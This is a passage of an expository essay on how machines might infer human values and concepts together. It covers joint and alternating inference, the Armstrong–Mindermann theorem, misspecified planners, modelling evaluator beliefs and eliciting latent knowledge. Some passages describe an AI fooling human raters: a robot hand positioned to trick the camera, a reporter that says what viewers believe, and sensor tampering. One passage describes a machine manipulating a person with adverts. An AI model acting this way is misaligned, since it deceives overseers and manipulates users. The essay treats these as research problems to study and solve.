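The weights sum to 0.44. The two rows in which Ana values keepsakes sum to 0.37, so the probability that she values them is now 0.37/0.44, or 0.84. The probability that she means "thing without use or meaning to me" is 0.39/0.44, or 0.89. One sentence has raised both of the machine's probabilities from 0.5.

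If concepts did not depend on values, all four rows would have a prior of 0.25, and the probability that Ana values keepsakes would be 0.71. It would still be above 0.5 because her values affect whether the toy means anything to her. The rest of the increase, from 0.71 to 0.84, occurs because concepts depend on values.

The effect is clearer if Ana then says that an unbroken plastic fork from a takeaway is rubbish. Suppose she would say this with probability 0.1 if she means "broken thing" and 0.9 if she means the other concept, regardless of what she values. Her remark is directly about the concept, not keepsakes, but it raises the probability that she values keepsakes from 0.84 to 0.91.

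A machine that settled the concept first could do much worse. If it used a dictionary definition of "broken thing" and never revised it, the machine would treat the remark about the toy as a slip and remain 80% confident that Ana values tidiness.

### Cases the data never reach

Joint inference can only separate hypotheses that predict different data. For any two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

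If both give the data the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds never change, however much data of that kind the machine collects.

Suppose "rubbish" could mean "thing without use or meaning to me" or "thing without use or meaning to anyone in my family", and the machine assigns the first meaning a probability of 75% and the second 25%. Ana lives alone, and nothing in her flat matters to her relatives unless it also matters to her, so both meanings classify every item there the same way. After she has sorted a thousand items, the machine's probabilities are unchanged. If she then inherits her aunt's house and the machine finds a box of her cousin's school reports in the attic, the thousand items don't help it decide whether to throw the box away.

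The machine can ask Ana about the reports, and her answer would immediately distinguish the two meanings. That works if both meanings are among the machine's hypotheses, since otherwise it would have no reason to ask, and if Ana has a settled view. She probably has one about school reports. But many people asked about a frozen brain would make up their minds as they answered, just as landowners and pilots had to make up theirs when aeroplanes arrived.

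### Many planners, many rewards

Some ambiguities remain even when the data cover every case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that already has a person's policy π, a complete rule for what the person would do in every situation. More observation can't help, because the machine can already predict everything the person would do. It must then split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

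Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. This can lead to large regret, which is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn and what the machine's policy earns. They apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible.

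Surprisingly, the paper's result still holds when we prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones, a preference that usually eliminates results like this. Several absurd pairs are very simple, as we can see by applying them to Ana, who keeps her grandmother's toy and sometimes loses her keys.

| Pair | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Keepsakes, among other things | Fairly well, with ordinary human mistakes |
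| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores what she wants |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly, by taking the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible, by taking the lowest immediate reward |
| (−p, −R) | The opposite of everything in the first row | As the first planner would if its reward were reversed |

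Here R_π gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, but a helpful machine would act very differently depending on which pair it accepted. If it accepted the last pair, it would try to get rid of Ana's keepsakes, because it would conclude that she has been failing to do so for years.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. For any pair that fits, applying p to R produces π in one short step, so no such pair can be much shorter than π itself. The second, third and fourth pairs consist of π plus a few lines of code, so they are all close to the minimum length. The last pair is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first.

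The sensible pair probably takes longer to describe than the absurd ones, because it also has to record which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. Suppose that π takes 10,000 bits to describe, an absurd pair takes 50 more, and the sensible pair takes 500 more. If the prior halves with every extra bit, it favours the absurd pair by 2^450 to 1. Since both pairs predict the same behaviour, no observation will change those odds.

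Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are near the minimum complexity (given a reasonable programming language), but they only argue informally that the sensible pair isn't. One of their arguments uses a well-known anchoring experiment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the exact strength of such effects for each product and person. They also cite evidence that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person over time. These arguments make it plausible that the sensible pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy. But the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on this. If the sensible pair were as simple as the absurd ones, preferring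 simplicity still wouldn't single it out, and the reversed pair would remain a candidate.

### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible pair could be the shortest in a contrived language if, say, the character "0" stood for it. They require only that the language can briefly express steps like "apply this planner to this reward" or "reverse the sign", as ordinary languages can. This seems fair, though it suggests that a designer could avoid the problem by choosing a language with people in mind, in which case the choice would contain the information that simplicity was supposed to provide.

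Another reply is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. This might rule out the third pair, which seems inefficient because it has to check every available action against the policy, but not the second, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help either, because each absurd pair has either a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Others have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and reward should be about equally complex. They answer that one could use one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

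A more promising reply is to examine how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has very strong cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and calls because she judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and calls because she judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. We could tell which was right if we could see whether her decision procedure used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

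This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. A variable named "probability of winning" in a computer program might represent something else, and the parts of a brain have no names. So a machine that looks inside people needs to work out their internal concepts first. The first dependency therefore returns, but in a milder form, because the machine might be able to tell whether some brain activity tracks cards or facial expressions by finding what causes it, without knowing what Alice wants.

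People often agree about what someone wants and when they have made a mistake, even though the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. One could be that people who say they made a mistake are usually right. Without such an assumption, Ana's apology for losing her keys is just another action that the absurd pairs can fit.

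They compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison may be slightly misleading, because what Ana wants is arguably a fact about Ana. That would make the theorem closer to Quine's problem with "gavagai", where several translations fit everything a speaker says. But when we decide which of her actions are mistakes, we do seem to be judging how she ought to choose.

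The theorem would hold even for a machine that had every human concept and only had values left to learn, so it isn't a consequence of the circular dependence. But concepts make the problem a little worse, because they give the machine another way to fit any behaviour. For example, "rubbish" could mean "the items on the list of things Ana throws away". That concept fits all her behaviour and is compatible with any values.

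Leftover uncertainty matters most when the machine can change how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override a person's choices, for instance by manipulative advertising. Suppose Ana's life is worth 10 to her if the machine leaves her alone, but the machine could show her adverts that make her buy mugs. It assigns a 99% probability to the hypothesis that the adverts would override her judgement and leave her with 9.95. It assigns the other 1% to the hypothesis that people influenced by adverts really do want what they buy, in which case the mugs would bring her to 20. Showing the adverts has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20, or about 10.05, which is more than 10, so the machine shows them. Both hypotheses predict that Ana will buy the mugs, so watching her buy them won't reduce the 1%.

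### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, designers get around the theorem by assuming a particular planner, usually the standard one with the reliability parameter β. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what such an assumption achieves and how wrong it can be before the machine draws wrong conclusions.

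Some of their results are encouraging. If the usual planner is right, a machine with complete knowledge of a person's behaviour in one environment can infer how the person would rank every policy there. Several reward functions still fit the behaviour, but their differences don't matter as long as the machine acts in the same environment. The machine can also be wrong about β without getting the ranking wrong. It can even be wrong about the whole pattern of mistakes and still find the best policies, provided the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Random slips satisfy this condition, but the behaviour of a smoker who wants to quit and usually lights up does not.

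The problem arises when the machine applies what it has learned to a new situation. Suppose Ana sends her broken toys to a shop that repairs half of them and loses the rest. She may want them back, rating a repair at +4 and a loss at −2, or she may want to be rid of them, rating a repair at −2 and a loss at +4. In both cases, sending a toy is worth +1 on average and keeping it is worth 0, so she sends it. If a better shop opens that repairs 90% of toys, sending one there is worth +3.4 on average in the first case and −1.4 in the second. A machine that had only watched her use the old shop could not tell whether she would like the new one.

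Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies the same way. If the probabilities of outcomes change at all between the environment where the machine learns and the one where it acts, two reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 in the new environment. The same holds if the machine plans with a different discount factor, the number γ that reduces the weight of a reward for each period of delay.

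The machine may also be wrong about the environment it learns in, or about the person's patience. Skalse and Abate show that even a small mistake of this kind can lead to what they regard as a very large error in the inferred values: however small the mistake, none of the standard planners can guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose Ana rates a repair at +100 and a loss at −98. Sending a toy is worth +1 on average if the shop repairs 50% of them, but −0.98 if it repairs 49%. If the machine assumes 49% when the true rate is 50%, the correct hypothesis about her values predicts that she will keep the toy. When she sends it, the machine wrongly treats her choice as evidence against that hypothesis.

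Patience can have a similar effect. Suppose someone gets 1 unit of enjoyment from a cigarette now and would suffer an expected harm of h units 20 years later. With γ = 0.9 per year, the harm counts for about 12% of its size, so the person smokes as long as h is below about 8.2. With γ = 0.97, it counts for 54%, and the person smokes only if h is below about 1.8. If the true values are h = 5 and γ = 0.9, a machine that assumes γ = 0.97 will infer that the smoker cares much less about illness than they do.

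These theorems describe the worst case. They show that a guarantee is impossible, but not how often large errors happen. Skalse and Abate note that their proof of a related result, about small errors in the observed behaviour, shows a problem only for people who are almost indifferent between everything. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong planners led to large errors but better planners led to smaller ones. Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In Ana's case, watching her use two shops with different repair rates would be enough. This doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, which fit her behaviour in every shop.

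In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate write that designers can make the planner more accurate mainly by adding detail by hand or by having the machine learn the planner from data. Some of the detail comes from psychology, such as evidence that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner separately from the reward and ran into serious practical difficulties.

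A machine's model of a person can be wrong about which options the person was choosing between, and this kind of error matters especially for concepts. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied machines that make this mistake and found that the results can be catastrophic. Someone who has no concept of a repair shop may throw a toy away without having rejected the idea of repairing it.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

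People often teach AI systems by rating their behaviour, and a rating depends on what the person thinks they are looking at. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, who were watching on video, approved when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera. A machine that treats this approval as a judgment of what the hand actually did wrongly learns to value that position. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed the hand had done.

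They describe each piece of behaviour by a list of features, which make up the evaluator's ontology. Feature i is present to a degree λᵢ, the evaluator believes it is present to a degree εᵢ, and the evaluator likes it by an amount rᵢ. Then

true value = Σ λᵢ rᵢ

rating = Σ εᵢ rᵢ

If the machine knows the features and the evaluator's beliefs, every rating gives it one equation about the unknown numbers rᵢ. In one of their examples, the machine wants to write stories for a child who cares about rule-breaking (r₁), non-linear storytelling (r₂), scariness (r₃) and moral lessons (r₄). The child rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4, which gives

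r₁ + r₄ = −3

r₂ + r₄ = 1

r₃ + r₄ = 0

3r₂ + 2r₄ = 4

The only solution is r₁ = −2, r₂ = 2, r₃ = 1 and r₄ = −1. So the child likes unusual storytelling and a bit of fear, and dislikes morals and rule-breaking. Four ratings are enough because the machine already has the right four concepts.

In another example, someone rates computer code and never notices a security flaw. The weight on security flaws then appears in none of the equations, so the machine could learn to reward them. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator notices solves the problem, even if they miss a flaw in another piece, as long as the machine's model of the evaluator accounts for that mistake. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears whenever the evaluator's beliefs about the examples are varied enough that some weighted sum of them matches the true features of any possible behaviour. The inference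 can therefore succeed even when the evaluator makes many mistakes.

All this assumes that the machine knows the evaluator's concepts, which can amount to assuming that it knows the evaluator's values. Lang and Forré give the example of a list with a single feature, "goodness", which the evaluator likes by an amount of 1. This list can represent anyone's values perfectly, but to know how much goodness each piece of behaviour contains, the machine must already know what the evaluator values. They therefore want a list whose features are easier to know than the values themselves. "Scariness" probably qualifies. "Harm" lies somewhere between scariness and goodness, because a machine that could measure the harm in every story would already have learned a good part of what people care about.

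Lang and Forré show that the machine can use a richer list of features than the evaluator's, as long as the evaluator's features, both as they are and as the evaluator believes them to be, are weighted sums of the features on the richer list. However, a richer list can leave more ambiguity. In their example, a robot hand presses a button on a 2 by 2 board that the evaluator sees only from below. Some ambiguity remains if the machine allows for the possibility that the evaluator values a position differently from its mirror image, but none remains if it assumes that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the board is.

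They suggest taking the richer list from a large AI model's internal representations, where researchers have found many human concepts in roughly the right form. The hardest part would be representing what the evaluator fails to notice. They consider instructing the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version of it from earlier in training. They describe these ideas as preliminary and did not test them.

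### Where the prior and the likelihood come from

The calculation about Ana used a table of numbers that the designer had to choose. If the designer had reversed the link between values and concepts, so that people who value keepsakes usually mean "broken thing" by "rubbish", Ana's statement about the toy would have left the probability that she values keepsakes at 0.5. The same statement can therefore give a probability of 0.84, 0.71 or 0.5, depending on what the designer believes about P(C | V).

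More data can correct this mistake. Suppose Ana says the same about other broken keepsakes, each time with the same probabilities as for the toy. With the reversed table, the probability that she values keepsakes rises to 0.87 after three statements in total and 0.98 after five. A bad prior gradually stops mattering because the hypotheses predict different data.

A mistake in the likelihood is more serious. Suppose Ana's mother is in the room, and Ana would politely deny that any family object is rubbish, whatever she values and whatever she means by the word. Her statements then contain no information about her values, and the machine should stay at 0.5. If it still uses the original table, it will reach 0.84 after one statement and 0.99 after three, and further polite remarks will make it more confident.

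Data about other people can't supply such numbers without an assumption that comes from outside the data. A machine could study thousands of households and count how often people who value keepsakes use each concept, but it would have to infer what those people value and what they mean in the same way. It could estimate the numbers for everyone at once, much as Lewis interpreted all calculators of one model together. But if the data from every household fit both a sensible pair of values and concepts and an absurd one, so will the data from the whole population.

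The designer doesn't have to put in the values the machine is looking for. The original table gives tidiness and keepsakes the same prior, 0.5, and pairs each with its own concept 80% of the time. To write it, the designer needed a view about how people with different values tend to talk, but not about which values Ana holds. Similarly, the assumption that people usually mean what they say helps the machine learn from both a miser and a saint, and wouldn't need to change if Ana turned out to care about something else. By contrast, the designer would have to fill in the list containing only "goodness" differently for every person.

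Assumptions about mistakes are harder to classify. In the cigarette example, if the designer treats the smoker's impatience as part of what the smoker wants, a helpful machine buys the cigarettes. If the designer treats it as a bias that gets in the way of what the smoker wants, the machine hides them. The smoker's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the designer's opinion about impatience determines what the machine does. The machine could ask the smoker instead, but if the smoker says they want to quit and then asks for a cigarette, it will need a further assumption about whether to go by the statement or the request.

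## Refining concepts and values step by step

Joint inference compares every combination of values and concepts. This is easy for a table with four rows, but 1,000 candidate sets of values and 1,000 candidate concepts make a million combinations. In alternating estimation, a machine instead guesses the person's values, finds the concept that best fits that guess, finds the values that best fit that concept, and continues until nothing changes. Each round checks only 2,000 candidates. Lewis mentioned a similar procedure as one way to work out Karl's attitudes and the meanings of his words.

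### What alternating estimation guarantees

If the current guesses are V and C, one round has two steps:

C′ = the concept that makes P(V, C′ | data) as high as possible

V′ = the values that make P(V′, C′ | data) as high as possible

Neither step can make the fit worse, because the machine can always keep its old concept in the first step and its old values in the second. If there are finitely many candidates and the machine switches only when switching improves the fit, it never returns to a pair of concept and values it has left, so it eventually stops. At that point, changing only the values or only the concept would not improve the fit, but changing both at once might.

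This can happen with Ana's remark that her grandmother's broken toy is not rubbish. Suppose the machine starts by guessing that she values tidiness. Given that guess, "broken thing" has a weight of 0.04 and "thing without use or meaning to me" has a weight of 0.03, so the machine picks "broken thing". Given that concept, tidiness has a weight of 0.04 and keepsakes only 0.01, so the machine keeps tidiness and stops. This pair has a probability of 0.04/0.44, or 0.09. If the machine starts from keepsakes instead, it picks the other concept and stops at a pair with a probability of 0.82. To get from the first pair to the second, it would have to pass through a combination that fits worse than the first, and it never moves to a worse fit.

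The trap exists because people's concepts depend on their values, which is the second dependency. Without it, all four combinations would have the same prior. Starting from tidiness, the machine would compare weights of 0.025 and 0.075 and pick "thing without use or meaning to me". It would then compare 0.075 for tidiness with 0.225 for keepsakes and switch its estimate of Ana's values to keepsakes. The dependency helped the machine learn more from one sentence in joint inference, but it makes the result of alternating estimation depend on the first guess.

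The simplest remedy is to start from several guesses and keep the best result. Another is to use both concepts at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of committing to one. If the machine assumes tidiness, the two concepts have probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7. Tidiness then scores 0.04^(4/7) × 0.03^(3/7), or about 0.035, while keepsakes score 0.01^(4/7) × 0.36^(3/7), or about 0.046, so the machine switches to keepsakes. This is a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It never makes the fit worse either, but it can also get stuck in larger problems.

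More evidence from Ana can also move the machine off the first pair if it is stuck there. Suppose she calls an unbroken plastic fork rubbish. Even if the machine still assumes she values tidiness, "thing without use or meaning to me" now fits better than "broken thing" (0.027 to 0.004). Once the machine has switched concepts, valuing keepsakes fits better than valuing tidiness (0.324 to 0.027).

The machine can't get unstuck by inventing evidence. Suppose it sees a broken vase, predicts that Ana would call it rubbish, and records the prediction as something she said. The correct probability that she values keepsakes is still 0.84, because she has said nothing new. But if the machine calculates the probability from its records, it gets 0.44 after one invented remark and 0.20 after two.

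### Learning concepts from questions of fact

Some researchers have hoped that a machine could learn human concepts and leave the values to people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People watch the predicted video and judge whether it looks good. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

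Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on plans simple enough for people to follow, and they hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. But it might instead learn to say what a human viewer would believe, which is correct for every simple plan but wrong whenever the video fools people.

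An honest reporter would need the concepts "diamond" and "pedestal", but apparently no human values, since people would use its answers to decide which plans they wanted. Miles doubts that this separation can last. According to *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a machine trained only on value-neutral questions can't extend our concepts to situations far from those in its training data. When people meet something strange enough, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values, which the training data leave out by design. A machine could therefore learn everyone's present concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict the revised ones. The change in land ownership after the invention of aeroplanes is a good example.

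Miles based the claim on conversations with Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, who was trying to prove something related. Flint and colleagues published their attempt in February 2022. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists it among dozens of posts on the vault problem and related problems.

### Extending a concept round by round

Flint and colleagues start with a question that has an objective yes-or-no answer in every case in some set C. The easy set, E, contains the cases that people can answer perfectly. We can describe any reporter by its decision boundary B, the set of cases in which it answers yes. Flint and colleagues want a reporter that satisfies two conditions:

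Safety: the true answer is yes in every case in B

Generalisation: B contains at least one case outside E

A safe reporter can answer no when the true answer is yes, because a person who relies on it loses less by rejecting a good plan than by accepting a disastrous one. Each condition is easy to meet without the other. A reporter that always answers no is safe, and one that guesses at random will probably say yes to something outside the easy set.

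Suppose we have an automatic method that finds such a reporter using only labelled cases from the easy set and a suitable predictor. A predictor is suitable if some simple function of its internal calculations would satisfy both conditions. For example, the function might answer yes whenever a certain artificial neuron is active. Requiring a suitable predictor makes the method's task easier because it guarantees that such a reporter exists.

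Let B₀ be the set of easy cases in which people answer yes, and B₁ the boundary of the first reporter. Neither contains a wrong yes, so neither does their union, B₀ ∪ B₁. We can add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and use the method again. If we can always find a suitable predictor, we can repeat this until there are no more cases to find.

Suppose the vault can be in 1,000 situations. The diamond is safe in 600 of them, and people can recognise 50 of those. Each round adds at least one more, so after at most 550 rounds the machine has found all 600 and can correctly answer no for the other 400. Flint and colleagues call the end of this process a fixed point, because another round would change nothing. They don't prove that the process reaches a fixed point when there are infinitely many cases.

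A machine at the fixed point would answer correctly even in cases that lead people to revise their concepts. Flint describes a paragliding event where whether a pilot had a licence mattered for legal and practical reasons. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid local licence. The people at the event could reasonably have fitted this pilot into the existing categories in several ways, and they chose one according to their goals. A machine that had fully extended the concept would have to make the same choice, even though it had started from answers to purely factual questions. Flint and colleagues ask where it could have learned about those goals.

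They conclude that no method can automatically satisfy both conditions when it starts from a limited set of easy cases. Their argument is informal, and they say they didn't find a formal proof. The conclusion doesn't rule out people studying a machine's internal workings piece by piece and finding their own concepts there. It also doesn't rule out ordinary machine learning, because that offers no guarantee of safety outside its training data.

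### Does the fixed point make sense?

The puzzle depends on which cases belong to C. At first, Flint and colleagues leave out cases where the question has no clear answer, which might include a diamond ground to dust inside the vault. One reader noticed that the puzzle about values comes from exactly these cases. If C excludes them, the machine at the fixed point answers only clear questions, and there is less reason to think it needed values to do so. If C includes them, we should doubt from the beginning that each round could find another correct answer. This seems to me a serious problem for the argument, because its two halves are plausible only for different sets of cases.

 

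The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, had already limited its aim in a similar way. It wanted models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly, meaning those with an unambiguous answer that the model knows. Another reader suggested that a reporter could say "ambiguous" in the remaining cases, and a planner could then choose only plans with a clear answer. For example, someone who wants nobody to burn in a volcano can aim for a future in which this is obviously true, without deciding whether every arrangement of molecules is a person.

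This works well for a single diamond but is restrictive for a concept like harm, which applies to many effects of the same plan. If a typical plan has 200 effects, and each independently has a 2% chance of being an unclear case of harm, fewer than 2% of plans would have no unclear cases.

Several readers also questioned the assumption that suitable predictors never run out. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because a suitable predictor already contains calculations from which a simple function can extract new correct answers. Flint and colleagues admit that they have no theory of when such predictors exist, though they would be surprised if the supply suddenly ended. In reply to one reader, Flint said that anyone who rejects the fixed point must deny at least one of three claims: that there is a true boundary, that the reporter can always generalise further, or that it stays safe. Flint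 thought denying any of these would be hard without giving up on the automatic method. But a method that generalised for 20 rounds and then stopped could still be very useful.

A method may keep improving forever without learning much. One of Flint's examples is a machine that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, starting from short and simple ones. A reader imagined an improvement that lets the machine ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay in each round. The machine can then correctly classify more essays every round, but even after infinitely many rounds it has learned nothing new about astrology.

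### Information and errors

Readers most often complained that a machine can't create information by repeatedly processing its own answers. If it has already drawn every correct conclusion from the original labels, the labels it produces afterwards add no information, just as the invented remark about the vase added none about Ana.

Flint agreed, but pointed out that real machines don't draw every conclusion at once. The rounds might be steps in one long calculation, like the lines of a proof, which also add nothing to the axioms. So the complaint doesn't settle how much information the original labels contained. For instance, a reporter that can tell whether the diamond is in the left half of the vault can safely answer yes to "Is it in the vault?" whenever it is in the left half, without needing a label for that answer.

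Information about values could have entered in at least two places. The first is the labels. A reader of the paragliding example suggested that answers about licences do reveal something about what the organisers care about, much as Ana's remark about the fork was evidence that she valued keepsakes. The second is the predictor, whose training data may contain far more than the labelled questions. If it has learned to predict how people behave at paragliding events, it may contain a good model of why they check licences. Flint and colleagues rule out values in the labelled questions, but not in the recordings of the world that the predictor learns from. This weakens the puzzle considerably, though it also means the machine would no longer be learning concepts without learning about values.

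Errors are a more practical difficulty. One reader imagined a system with 20 switches, and so 2^20, or about a million, possible states. Half of the states are safe, and people have labelled 20 of them. If each round adds one state, the machine needs about 524,000 rounds to find the rest. If it makes a mistake once in 1,024 rounds, we should expect about 512 wrong labels, and the probability of having none is about 10^−223. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but in practice a wrong label would become training data for later rounds and could cause further mistakes.

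Flint proposed reducing the errors by training several reporters and accepting a new case only when they all agree. Two reporters that are each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases if their mistakes were independent. Giving one a camera and the other a microphone could make their mistakes more independent. But another reader replied that any number of reporters can be wrong in the same 1% of cases, and then requiring them to agree would not reduce the errors.

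A different reader suggested that the machine should become less confident as it moves further from the original labels, and Flint approved. If each round is 99% reliable when the previous labels are correct, the machine should be about 90% confident in a case it first reaches in the tenth round, and only 37% in one it first reaches in the hundredth. Its confidence would fall too low for it to rely on its answers long before it reached the fixed point, so the puzzle about unlimited extrapolation wouldn't arise.

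### Knowing when to stop

Flint and colleagues anticipated that a machine might extend a concept some way and then stop. They answered that knowing when to stop also requires values, because people have most reason to change a concept when it no longer serves their goals. To recognise those moments, a machine would have to know a lot about those goals.

Flint later illustrated this with a robot that operates on a pet dog and turns its whole body into a mirror image. Every organ looks normal, but the dog will starve, because many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms and the dog can no longer use the ones in ordinary food. An owner who didn't know this would call the dog healthy. We would want the machine to recognise that its concept "healthy" may not extend to this case. But it should have no such doubts if the dog has only been moved or rotated, or if someone mirrors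 the diamond in the vault. Flint thinks the machine could tell these cases apart only by knowing what people value in dogs and diamonds.

But physics explains much of the difference. A perfect diamond crystal is identical to its mirror image, whereas a mirror-image dog interacts differently with nearly everything it eats. A machine that predicted the dog's next month would find that it had normal organs but could not live on dog food, even though every healthy dog so far had been able to. The machine could notice this without knowing that anyone loved the dog. Similarly, a machine could notice that the foreign pilot had experience but no licence, when the other pilots had either both or neither.

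The machine needs values to decide which of these separations matter. If every unlicensed pilot in the training data was called John, Sarah or Kelly, an unlicensed pilot called Peter would also break a pattern. A machine that stopped at every broken pattern would hardly get beyond its training data. Some differences also matter to one person but not to another. If the diamond had a tiny inscription, the mirror image would reverse it. That might upset someone whose grandmother had it engraved, but not someone who kept the stone as an investment.

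Even a rule based on confidence needs some information about values. Suppose a plan gains 1 if the machine's answer is right and loses 9 if it is wrong. The plan is worthwhile only if the machine is more than 90% confident. If each round is 99% reliable, its confidence stays above that threshold for ten rounds. If a mistake loses 49 instead, the threshold rises to 98%, and the machine should stop after two rounds. But the machine doesn't need to know exactly what people want to see that killing the dog is worse than leaving it with a slight limp.

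Flint and colleagues are probably right that a machine can't stop at the best point without knowing about values, but it can stop somewhere safe with much less knowledge. One reader similarly suggested that a machine could answer only the cases that clearly don't go too far, such as those that follow logically from the training data, and refuse the rest. Its usefulness would depend on how many of the cases people need answered lie between the obvious ones and the ones it can safely refuse.

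Flint has also worried about a regress. To work out what the concept "thermodynamics" refers to, we may have to study the people who shaped it and what they wanted. Flint points out that understanding them could require understanding their concepts, and then the earlier minds that shaped those. A learner that needed a complete account at every stage would never finish, but the regress is less of a threat to one that can start with a rough idea of what people wanted and correct it later.

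### Reflective equilibrium

The objection about creating information doesn't apply to a learner that keeps asking people new questions, because their answers can supply information that was missing from the original data. Philosophers have long refined their own concepts in this way. They propose a general principle, compare it with their judgements about particular cases, and adjust whichever seems less secure. They aim for reflective equilibrium, where their principles and judgements fit together.

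For example, a philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief. Someone then describes a person who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and seems justified, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. The philosopher can change the definition or, less plausibly, decide that the belief is knowledge after all. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, explains in an essay on AI and philosophy that intuitions usually get substantial but limited weight in this process, and that the simplicity and appeal of the principles also count.

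This resembles alternating estimation, with principles and verdicts in place of values and concepts, and it can also reach different results. Ana might start with the principle that broken things are rubbish and then realise that it applies to her grandmother's toy. She could make her views consistent either by giving up the principle and keeping the toy, or by keeping the principle and throwing the toy away. In the earlier calculation, one pair was much more probable because there was already a fact about what Ana valued. If she hasn't yet made up her mind, there may be no such fact, and a machine that chose the order of her questions could influence which result she reached. Carlsmith acknowledges that philosophers can end up endorsing different ways of harmonising their views.

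### Feedback that the machine can reinterpret

Abram Demski's research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, is about learning how one should behave. Demski distinguishes this from learning values, because norms result from complicated negotiations between people and needn't maximise any particular set of values. A follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, calls for a learner that treats no piece of human feedback as certainly correct and can reinterpret old feedback when it learns more about the people who gave it.

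Under Demski's proposal, a machine that had taken Ana's polite remarks in front of her mother at face value could later learn that people are polite around their parents and reconsider what she said. The iteration that Flint and colleagues describe has no such step, because a case keeps its label permanently once it enters the easy set.

Demski wants people to be able to give feedback at several levels. They might correct what the machine thinks about an object, what it thinks they value, or how it learns what they value. They should also be able to criticise its reasoning directly, even if they can't say what harm it would do. The machine has to generalise from the comments it gets, because nobody can comment on every thought. It also has to apply lessons from one level to others, since few people will comment on the higher levels.

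Demski rejects one obvious design, adding a supervisor to judge the rest of the system, because nothing would then judge the supervisor. Instead, each hypothesis about how to behave would also include claims about which hypotheses, itself included, are trustworthy. This is circular too, because how much the machine trusts a hypothesis may depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. New evidence against one hypothesis can also change how much the machine trusts all the others that this hypothesis supported or counted against. Demski says it is quite unclear how such a system should update, and that it seems to violate Bayes' rule. Two opposed hypotheses could each support only itself, and the machine would then need human feedback to choose between them. The agenda is therefore a useful list of requirements for refining concepts and values together, but it doesn't yet provide a method.

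### Asking when a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the theorem about absurd planners, has a more concrete proposal, called concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he uses the term "model splintering" for when the features behind a goal no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal to situations where this happens. Sometimes there is one obvious way to do this, since a car painted a new colour is still a car. Sometimes there are several, as with the old idea of temperature, which has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm something feels.

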